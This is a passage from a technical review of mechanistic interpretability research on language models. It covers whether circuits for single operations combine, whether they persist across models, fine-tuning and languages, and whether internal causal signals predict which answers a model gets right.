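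That comparison doesn't tell us much, because either single-operation circuit might match the two-step circuit nearly as well as the union does. In a more useful test, the researchers used the union to choose five layers that would get extra trainable parameters while the model learned the two-step problems. The model reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when they chose layers with the two-step circuit itself and 62.3% when they chose at random. The single-operation circuits therefore helped somewhat to predict which layers would need to change for a combined task, though the gain over random layers was only about three points.

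He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to build the catalogue itself. Their method, ModCirc, looks for a vocabulary of modules that meets five criteria:

- **Consistency:** the largest share of tasks in which the module has the same described function.
- **Locality:** the module's parts are close together in the model and behave similarly, compared with parts outside it.
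- **Reusability:** the share of tasks whose circuits contain the whole module.
- **Composability:** when one module feeds another, the mutual information between their outputs, meaning how much one output reveals about the other.
- **Globality:** the vocabulary, and the number of modules in any one circuit, stay below set limits.

ModCirc turns every task into multiple-choice questions and uses attribution patching to find the ten most important parts in each layer. It keeps the parts that appear in more than one task's circuit. A second neural network, trained to favour locality and composability, then divides these parts into modules. Finally, GPT-4 uses the words that activate each module to describe what the module does.

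He et al. used ModCirc to build a vocabulary from four medical tasks in Med-LLaMA, an eight-billion-parameter model, and tested it on four others. Reusability was 0.32 to 0.37, well above the 0.21 for the best simpler method. Consistency was only 0.26 to 0.40, about the same as for the simpler methods, which included ordinary clustering and random selection. ModCirc was thus better at finding parts that recur, but not at finding parts that do the same thing each time, the kind a catalogue needs.

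Its composability scores weren't better than those of the simpler methods either, and the measure is weak because a module that just copied its input would score very well. He and colleagues didn't test whether combined modules could do a new task.

They also trained ModCirc on four ordinary language tasks in GPT-2 Small, then applied it to two tasks with known circuits. It recovered 23 of 25 components for the Mary-and-John task and seven of eight for forming acronyms. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many irrelevant components it also picked up. The descriptions were also vague. One of them, "extracting contextual relevance", covered both choosing a name and copying a capital letter, and was not specific enough to predict an answer.

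### Passing a result from one operation to another

Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, ran combined operations inside general language models. They identify an operation by how it changes the model's internal state, rather than by which heads or neurons carry it out:

1. Choose two points in the model, and learn to read a variable from the activations there and to write in a new value without disturbing anything else.
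2. Fit a rule that predicts the state at the second point from the state at the first, and test it on new states and prompts.
3. Write the predicted state into the model and check that the remaining layers give the answer it implies.
4. Feed the predicted output of one rule into another rule, and check the final answer.

The first test used compiled transformers, where the right answers were known. The method correctly decided whether two operations were the same in all 66 pairs. Comparing attention heads gave the right answer for 33 pairs, which is no better than chance.

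Other compiled models turned and flipped a square. The researchers learned each operation from models that used it alone, then predicted the results of ten held-back combinations from each of the eight starting positions. All 80 predictions were correct, including those for combinations where order matters because a turn followed by a flip can differ from a flip followed by a turn.

Chen and colleagues studied table lookup in pretrained models. They used one prompt with a question about Alice's job and another, with a different table, about Bob's city. When they copied an activation from the first prompt into the second, the model answered "Lima", Alice's city in the second table. The activation therefore determined which record the model read, while the second prompt supplied the field and the table. This worked every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.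 They call the two operations SELECT, which picks the record, and LOAD, which reads a value from it.

In the most ambitious experiments, the researchers linked LOAD to ADD and COMPARE, two operations they had found in separate tasks. Copying activations directly from one operation to another never worked, because the operations represent numbers differently. The researchers therefore fitted one map that turns each operation's output into a common form and another that turns the common form into the form the next operation uses. They fitted both maps on the original tasks and changed nothing for the new ones.

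The table compares the linked operations with two ordinary ways of using the model: having it answer immediately, and having it do one step at a time, with each result written into the next prompt.

| Task | Operations | Linked | Immediate answer | Step by step in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost of a rover's route | LOAD twice, ADD | 71% | 93% | 95% |
| Production quota | ADD, COMPARE | 83% | 58% | 97% |
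| Catalogue prices | LOAD twice, COMPARE | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| Sensor alert (Qwen) | LOAD, ADD, COMPARE | 81% | 33% | 100% |
| Sensor alert (Gemma) | LOAD, ADD, COMPARE | 81% | 32% | 81% |

In the sensor task, the model has to look up a reading, add a correction and compare the result with a threshold. To check that the links carried real values, Chen and colleagues switched the lookup to a different station. In 99% of cases in Qwen and 92% in Gemma, the final answer changed to the one the new reading implied. They also found that the models use the same directions in their own computations. Swapping activations only along those directions changed the answer to the expected one 89–99% of the time, while swapping everything else almost never did.

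This is the best evidence so far that operations from separate tasks in a general language model can work together, but connecting them through text usually worked better. Qwen's linked chain was always right when the corrected reading was above or below the threshold, but only 42% right when the two were equal. Gemma's was 72% right when they differed and 100% right when they were equal.

Longer chains were less accurate. With ten operations, accuracy on unequal comparisons fell to 85%, while accuracy with text stayed above 99%. The 85% slightly overstates how accurate the arithmetic was, because a comparison can come out right when the sum is slightly wrong. Each link passed on the exact number only 86–94% of the time.

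An outside program also placed the inputs and started each operation in turn. In one test, Qwen itself wrote the plan for this program correctly for all 400 questions. That doesn't show that Qwen combines the operations by itself when someone simply asks it the question.

### Did anyone predict an untested combination?

In compiled transformers, Chen and colleagues derived the results of new combinations from single operations and then checked them. In the pretrained models, they fixed the operations and links before running the new tasks, so each changed input had a definite expected answer. These predictions covered the model's behaviour under intervention, but not how accurate the linked programs would be or how the unmodified model would perform.

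The other studies came less close to predicting a model's answers. Mondorf and colleagues tried the union of the repeat and reverse circuits on every single-string task, found that it could perform echo, and explained the result afterwards. Tang and colleagues predicted the direction of an edit's effect on accuracy, but not its size. Wang, Hu and colleagues used circuits for simple tasks to choose layers for training on a combined task, which predicts something about training rather than about the model's answers.

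The results for immediate answers suggest that an unmodified model's behaviour would be hard to forecast. Qwen has working versions of LOAD, ADD and COMPARE, so a researcher with a catalogue might have expected it to handle the sensor task. Without writing out the steps, it got 33% right, and on the unequal comparisons it was right about half the time, no better than guessing between "above" and "below". The catalogue-price task also needs two kinds of operation, but the model's immediate answers to it were right 96% of the time. The researcher couldn't have told from a list of the operations which of the two tasks the model could do without writing out the steps.

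## Whether the same circuits appear in other models and persist through training

Researchers usually trace a circuit in one model at one point in its training. But developers replace their models every few months, and often train a finished model further for a particular use. If the circuits changed every time, researchers would have to find them again in each version, and couldn't use known circuits to predict the behaviour of a model they hadn't yet examined.

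### What counts as the same circuit

An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If head 7 in layer 13 tracks whether a subject is plural, there is no reason to expect head 7 to do the same after the model is retrained from different random starting weights. Comparing circuits across models therefore requires another way to match them. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) suggests five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond. The table adapts his list and adds the prediction each kind of match would support.

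| What the models share | Meaning | What it would help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The parts are in the same layer, or equally far through the model | Where to look for the circuit |
| Role | Some parts do the same job, wherever they are | Which types of part a new model contains |
| Algorithm | The parts pass information to each other in the same steps | Which inputs cause which mistakes |
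| Geometry | The models arrange the same information in the same way in their activations or weights | Whether a direction found in one model works in another |
| Timing | The parts form at the same point in training | When a new model will gain an ability |

Trott regards a shared role as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, but knowing that role isn't enough to predict a model's answers. Two models could both have heads that copy a name to the output but use different rules to choose the name, and they would then make different mistakes.

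### When induction heads form

Induction heads are the best example of a circuit that recurs across models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott says they match in role, timing, relative position and connections, but that he knows of no study of whether they also match in weight space.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly after a model has seen roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, models become much better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. This difference was less than 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 afterwards. The probability a model typically gave the right token was therefore at most 16% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th before the window, and about 50% higher afterwards. The difference in loss stayed near 0.4 for the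 rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes.

One-layer models never showed this jump, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The researchers then changed the architecture so that a head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier in training than before.

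Someone training a similar transformer could therefore forecast roughly when it will become good at continuing repeated text, and also a new kind of mistake it will make. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Models got worse at predicting "Potter" there during the transition because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

Forecasting how much a model will eventually learn from context is harder. Other mechanisms may form during the same period of training, for example if that is when the model first learns to combine layers. The constant difference of 0.4 between loss on the 50th and 500th tokens could also hide later changes. Loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the model may need additional mechanisms to keep loss on the 500th token 0.4 lower.

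A model can also replace one mechanism with another as it trains. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied small transformers on an artificial task. Early in training, first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers. By the end, removing this direct contribution reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because induction heads in the second layer were producing the answers.

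The token count may not carry over to models with a different context length either. Muşat and colleagues found that in a simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make that time about four times as long. Nobody knows whether this holds for full-scale models.

### The same steps with different heads

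Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, the later-years task, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints for each model, covering 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

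Models of different sizes, except the weakest, learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Most formed induction heads soon after two billion tokens. Mover heads appeared between two and eight billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the Mary-and-John task. Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing as support for the quantization theory, since all the models trained on the same text and so had the same number of chances to learn each skill.

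Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 became a mover head after four billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main head for promoting the next member of a sequence, in layer 5, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers worked out the steps of the Mary-and-John circuit at the end of training and found them much the same as in GPT-2 Medium. They then measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head. These were induction and duplicate-token heads at the first step, inhibition heads at the second, and mover heads at the last, along with heads that lower the logit of the repeated name.

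Once the circuit had formed, the expected heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the last step and generally more than 50% at earlier steps. These shares held in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and didn't shift sharply when heads swapped roles.

This is good evidence that the types of head persist, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm does. Heads of other types could account for almost half of the effect at the earlier steps. The test for the first step was also loose, because any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score qualified. The researchers tested the algorithm's stability on only one task, and they point out that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

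Larger models also had larger circuits, because they spread each task over more attention heads. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

### Retraining the same model

The models in that study were all from the Pythia family, so their circuits might match because of shared design choices. Retraining one architecture from different random starting weights shows how much varies when the design and data stay the same.

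Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across separately trained copies of the same model. They used 26 small architectures, the largest the size of GPT-2 Small, and trained 50 copies of each architecture with two to eight layers and five copies of each with 12. For every head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention patterns, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

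In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 may overstate the similarity, because each head is scored on its best match out of eight. Similarity also fell as prompts got longer. Some of the instability may be avoidable, because using an optimiser with weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text.

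The residual stream was more similar between copies than the heads were. That would make sense if copies divide the computation differently but produce similar totals. But the researchers used a different measure for the residual stream, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. That measure also ignores rotations, so a high score doesn't mean two copies represent a piece of information along the same direction.

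Trott studied a simpler part, the previous-token head, in nine copies each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged after about two billion training tokens in all four sizes, slightly earlier in the larger models. Their positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the results don't show that they had the same effect on the output.

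### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower dataset. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether a circuit from Llama-7B survived fine-tuning. They told the model what was in each of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", then asked what one box contained.

The circuit has 72 heads in four groups. One group gathers information about each statement, another detects the position of the right object, and a third passes that position to the end of the prompt. The last group uses the position to find the object and copy it. The researchers ran the same 72 heads alone in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

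| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (original model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% at most. The original circuit clearly persisted through training on arithmetic, and its heads worked better afterwards, but they didn't account for the whole improvement. When the researchers traced new circuits in the arithmetic-trained models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of those in the original circuit. The additional heads performed the same functions as the original ones.

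Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the arithmetic models. Those outputs already contain the answer, so we learn little from this about how the better models found it. Copying the position signal also helped substantially. This result is more informative because Llama still had to use the signal to find the object, so the models must represent positions in compatible ways. That compatibility is less surprising than it would be between separately trained models, because all four models started from the same weights.

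### Across languages

A multilingual model could use a separate grammar circuit for each language or share one across several. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compares how Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. In both languages, the same attention head in layer 13 signals whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron in that layer responds to the signal, promoting plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

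The researchers found the direction of this signal using only English sentences. Adding it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects made the model prefer singular verbs. This is strong evidence that the model uses the same signal in both languages.

Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with the same role. The three heads are in different layers, but each is about four-fifths of the way through its model. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects.

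English and Spanish are fairly similar, so Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models with three to nine billion parameters. Their prompts gave a verb and a pronoun and asked for the correct verb form. They patched each head to measure its effect, then checked whether the same heads mattered in different languages. Among 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Similarity was much lower when they compared these languages with Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs don't change with the subject.

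English is a useful test because only the "he speaks" form of its verbs differs from the others. When a prompt involved that form, all six models processed English with heads more like those they used for the 24 languages. Whether heads are shared therefore seems to depend on the grammatical operation, not just on how similar the languages are.

It is less clear that the shared heads do the same thing. Gidi and colleagues report a similarity of 0.93 between their attention patterns in different languages, but they reduced each pattern to three numbers: the shares of attention on the pronoun, the verb and everything else. Heads with quite different functions could look alike in such a coarse summary. Even the average patterns for languages with and without agreement would have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

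The amount of sharing can change during training and differ between models. Sharing tended to increase over training in BLOOM-1.7B, whereas Li and Subramani found that consistency across prompts fell in OLMo. *What, Where, and How* (2026) studied programming languages and found that the ranking by amount of sharing was consistent across models, though the amounts differed.

### Predicting an unstudied model

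A researcher has good reason to expect certain types of head in a new model. Mover and inhibition heads appear in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia, and induction heads are more widespread. At a broader level, all six models in Han and colleagues' survey had the same four domains. She wouldn't know in advance which heads these were, but she could find them with standard tests for each type.

A researcher who finds similar heads in another model could still be wrong about what they do for a task. Removing the negative mover heads should help GPT-2 Small predict the correct name, but removing their counterparts in GPT-2 Medium or Pythia should hurt, because those heads work against the wrong name. A prediction based on GPT-2 Small would therefore be wrong about whether removing the heads helps or hurts.

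We can predict a new model's answers only if it uses the same algorithm and we know how well it carries out each step. Llama-7B and the versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic seem to track what is in each box in the same way, yet their accuracy differs by 16 percentage points. Knowing the shared algorithm might help us predict what kind of mistake a model will make, but not how often.

Using a direction from one model in another requires the closest match between them, because both must represent the information in the same geometry. Prakash and colleagues found such a match only between models that started from the same weights. For separately trained models, the evidence is of similar shapes, such as the curves that Llama and Claude both use to track how close they are to a limit, so a researcher would have to find the directions again in each new model.

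Most of these comparisons involve models with nine billion parameters or fewer, doing tasks that even small models can learn. Fine-tuning on conversations or arithmetic also changes a model much less than the long reinforcement learning that developers now use for reasoning and agentic work, so the survival of Llama-7B's circuit is weak evidence that circuits survive that kind of training.

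## Predicting which answers a model will get right

To predict a particular answer, a researcher needs to know both the model's algorithm and whether that algorithm is working properly on the prompt.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers a model will get right. They assumed that a model that reliably answers a kind of question must have a systematic method for it. If the model stops using that method on an unusual prompt, its answer is probably wrong.

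### Finding a variable inside the model

Huang and colleagues took their causal models from earlier research. For the Mary-and-John task, the causal model's only intermediate variable is the position (first or second) of the name that occurs once. The answer is the name in that position.

To find where Llama-3-8B-Instruct stores the position, they used distributed alignment search, the method that later located the base-10 adder in Llama-3.1-8B. It copies an activation from one prompt (the source) into another (the base), but only along a set of learned directions. If those directions hold the position, the model should now answer the base prompt with the name in the source's position. Each such copy, called an interchange intervention, changes the base activation to

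h_new = h_base + QᵀQ (h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the residual stream vectors for the two prompts, and the rows of Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and Q had one row, (0.6, 0.8). A base vector of (5, 0) has a component of 3 along this direction, and a source vector of (0, 10) has a component of 8. The formula adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base vector, giving (8, 4), whose component along the direction is 8, the same as the source's. The part of the base vector at right angles to the direction doesn't change.

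Training adjusts Q, and leaves the model's weights alone, to minimise the average of

−log P(answer implied by the causal model, given h_new)

over many pairs of prompts. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, all made from prompts that Llama had answered correctly. The share of pairs for which the intervention produces the implied answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

### Two forecasts from one variable

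Suppose the new prompt is an English sentence with Chinese names. Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu are working at a school, and Li Qingzhao decides to give a computer to someone. The right answer is Ouyang Xiu, the second name.

The first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the position signal from this prompt still works in other prompts:

1. Llama answers the new prompt. If it says "Ouyang Xiu" and has used its usual method, its position variable should hold "second".
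2. The researcher copies that variable into a prompt that Llama has already answered correctly, such as the one about Mary and John where the answer is "Mary". If the variable holds "second", Llama should now answer "John".
3. She repeats this with other prompts that Llama has answered correctly. The score is the share of them in which the answer changes as expected, or the average probability of the expected answer.

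A high score predicts that "Ouyang Xiu" is right. The researcher can also work out the expected position from the new prompt, but then she already knows the right answer and doesn't need a forecast. The method is useful in practice only when she takes the position from the model's answer, so she can use it only to assess an answer the model has already given.

Value probing takes less compute. The researcher trains a linear classifier to tell "first" from "second" using only the readings along the learned directions, again on prompts that Llama answered correctly. She applies it to the new prompt and uses the probability of the more likely class as her score. She predicts a right answer if the classifier gives "second" a probability of 0.98, and a mistake if it gives 0.52, because the signal is then close to the boundary between the two positions. This method doesn't use the model's answer,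 so it can't catch cases where the position is clear but the model writes the wrong name.

### Results on five tasks

The researchers compared these methods with two simpler kinds. One used the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own answer. The other used probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. Most probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, whether or not that token had a known role in the task.

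They measured success by AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

On prompts like those used to find the mechanism, the causal methods had no clear advantage. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on names, but an ordinary probe did better on two of the five tasks and confidence did better on another. The researchers then changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect how to solve it. The table shows Llama's accuracy before and after each change, and the AUC-ROC for predicting which answers to the changed prompts were right. "Best rival" is the highest score among the versions of confidence and the probes that ignored the causal model.

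| Task | Change | Accuracy | Best rival | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| | Typos | 96% → 80% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Names (Mary and John) | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| | Reworded question | 98% → 71% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Which country is a city in? | Different language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
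| | Different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Different option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| | Extra misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Refusing questions about Harry Potter | Longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | Reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This is a difference in points, since counterfactual simulation averaged about 0.86 over the ten changes and the best single rival, a version of confidence, averaged about 0.72. Choosing the best rival for each change would raise the rivals' average to 0.80 and reduce the gain to six points, but a researcher wouldn't know which to choose, because confidence was the best rival for six changes and a probe for the other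 four.

Value probing averaged only about 0.75. A conventional probe did slightly better, at 0.78, when the researchers trained it at the location of the causal variable instead of always using the last token. So part of the benefit comes from knowing where in the model the causal variable is.

The gain was small or absent on exam questions, and also on Harry Potter when the passages were longer. The authors suggest that their causal model includes only the multiple-choice format of the exam questions because the questions cover so many subjects. We can learn little from how Llama selects an option about whether it knows the subject, such as international law.

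One experiment with cities suggests that counterfactual simulation is most useful when a model's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether its answer is right. Each prompt began with two examples from the same country, then asked about a city in a different country. With examples from Vietnam, Llama's accuracy was 89%, and one version of confidence scored 0.90 at predicting which answers were right. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and that score fell to 0.69. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 in both cases.

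The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the methods look more useful than they would be in practice. An AUC-ROC in the high 0.80s implies that a method could catch about 80% of wrong answers while also flagging about 20% of right ones. On a task where the model is 96% accurate, only about one in seven of the flagged answers would be wrong.

### Testing the same methods on code

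*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested both methods on a harder problem. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each was correct. The aim was to predict which of these answers were right. The models judged the programs poorly, with accuracies of 57% to 74% when correct and incorrect programs were weighted equally.

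The researchers trained each method on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another. They also trained on competition problems and tested on more practical tasks from a different benchmark. The table gives the AUC-ROC in each case.

| Method | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, new language | Qwen, new benchmark | gpt-oss, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
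| Ordinary probe | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Value probing | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The causal methods had a small but significant lead for Qwen when the language changed. For gpt-oss, neither was significantly better than the best alternative. No method transferred reliably to the new benchmark, where both causal methods did slightly worse than guessing for Qwen.

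For Qwen, the lead came from the directions that distributed alignment search found. When Campos and colleagues trained the value probe on random sets of six directions instead, it scored 0.48 to 0.61 on new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 with the six learned directions.

But the methods were mostly detecting which programming problems Qwen judged badly. Among programs for the same problem, every trained method scored only about 0.62. In a related test of whether the programs were correct, a probe that used only the problem, before Qwen had written any code, did as well as one that used the finished program, as long as the language stayed the same. Knowing that a problem is hard helps in deciding what to check, but it isn't evidence about whether a mechanism worked on one program rather than another.

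Campos and colleagues also found that directions that control a model's answer don't always predict whether it will be correct. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the learned directions produced the intended verdict at least 91% of the time, yet readings along them predicted correctness no better than readings along random directions. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar in a few early layers of Llama. They suggest that a model may compute some variables easily whether its final answer is right or wrong. Such a variable would be part of the mechanism but wouldn't help detect mistakes.

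### Sums in digits and in words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) needed only a list of important neurons, whereas counterfactual simulation requires a causal model of the task. They gave 2,000 addition and subtraction problems to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem appeared in digits, as in "44 + 22 =", and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

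For each model and format, the researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt. They paired each problem with a version that had its plus and minus signs switched, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. The output measure M was how strongly the model preferred its answer to the original problem over its answer to the switched one, scaled to be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the switched one. Because M uses the model's own answers, the researchers didn't need to know the right ones and could also study formats in which the model was usually wrong.

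A model's digit circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits. The researchers then calculated two quantities:

- **Circuit overlap** is the Jaccard index between the digit circuit and the top 1% of neurons for another format. It describes a whole format.
- **Circuit loading** describes a single problem. It is the sum of that problem's attribution scores over the neurons in the digit circuit.

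A loading of 0.6 means that copying the circuit's activations from the original problem into the switched one would restore an estimated 60% of the model's preference for its original answer.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
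| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

All the overlaps are well above the 0.005 expected for random sets of this size. They are in the same order as the accuracies, but the sizes of the gaps don't match. Spanish and Italian have almost the same overlap, yet median accuracy is more than twice as high in Spanish.

The correlations across models are suggestive at best. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.92. Some of the models belong to the same family, so they aren't 13 independent cases. A generally better model might also have both higher overlap and higher accuracy without one causing the other.

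The results for individual problems are stronger evidence because they compare answers from the same model in the same format. Higher loading was associated with right answers in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in which answers are right.

De Varda and colleagues checked this by patching the digit circuit directly instead of relying on the estimate. The more of the model's preference the patch restored on a problem, the more likely the model was to have solved it. This held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the link was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

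#### Why failure is easier to predict

When loading was low, the models almost always got the answer wrong. When it was high, they were more likely to be right, but the outcome was much less certain. A researcher can therefore predict failure with more confidence than success.

We would expect this if the digit circuit does a necessary step and other steps can still fail. A model has to read "forty-four" correctly before it can add, and produce the answer afterwards. Llama's base-10 adder has the same limitation on questions about months, where the model often adds correctly but can't turn the sum back into a month.

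Part of the asymmetry may reflect how bad the models were at sums in words. If a model gets 7% of Italian problems right, someone who always predicts failure will be right 93% of the time. The link between loading and accuracy doesn't depend on the models doing badly, though. When the researchers chose new samples in which Llama-3.1-8B got 80% of the answers right, the correlations were still 0.30 to 0.38. They didn't report whether failure remained easier to predict than success in these samples.

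In the same samples, a circuit found in any of the four formats, not just digits, predicted accuracy in every other format, with correlations of at least 0.26. This supports the idea of shared arithmetic neurons. So does Naganna and colleagues' finding that the highest-ranked neurons were the ones most often shared between symbols, word problems and code, while lower-ranked ones were increasingly specific to one format.

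However, the circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. When de Varda and colleagues built the digit circuit only from problems that Llama got wrong, loading on it was almost unrelated to accuracy on problems written in words. They had only 400 problems that Llama got wrong, compared with 1,600 that it got right, so noise may explain some of the difference.

### Comparison with the model's own uncertainty

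The alternative that takes the least computation is to measure the entropy of the model's prediction at the end of the prompt. Entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate it from a single run, without knowing anything about circuits.

For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues combined five predictors of correctness in one statistical model: loading, entropy, the average log-probability of Llama's answer, and two probes trained on 2,000 problems written in digits. They divided the explained variation in correctness among the five. Where predictors carried the same information, they averaged each one's contribution over every order in which the predictors could be added.

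| Share of variation explained | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |
| Circuit loading | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

Loading explained nearly as much as entropy in English but far less than entropy in the other two languages. It explained at least as much as either probe in all three, even though the probes were trained on problems with known answers and scored above 0.9 on sums written in digits. These results come from one model, so we don't know whether the ranking holds for the other twelve.

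For someone who only wants to know which answers to check, entropy is a better starting point than loading, which takes more computation and requires a matched problem and a circuit to compare with. But loading remained a significant predictor in all three languages after the researchers accounted for the other four predictors, so using both should give a somewhat better forecast than entropy alone.

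High entropy shows that the model is unsure, while low loading gives a clue to where the problem lies, because it suggests that the model isn't using the neurons it relies on for sums in digits. But de Varda and colleagues didn't work out what those neurons compute, and they say they have no theory of when the relationship should hold. An earlier study, *Circuit Stability*, made a broader forecast, using the stability of circuits to predict how well models generalise.

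Other comparisons between internal signals and uncertainty give mixed results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes beat output-based measures on questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, but only matched them on standard questions. This makes sense, because a model that has learned a misconception may be confident about it. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) uses a different internal signal: how large an intervention it takes to disturb an answer. Right answers took larger interventions on average in every model and dataset, but the strength of the effect varied.

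*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding test, a competition on olympiad mathematics. Entrants get a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether it will still succeed after a specified kind of change, such as different side lengths for a triangle. Such a prediction is closer to what a researcher would want from a circuit than a score for an answer the model has already given. In preliminary tests on an eight-billion-parameter model, the organisers tried two methods that don't use circuits. A simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures have wide margins of error.

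### What the model will say instead

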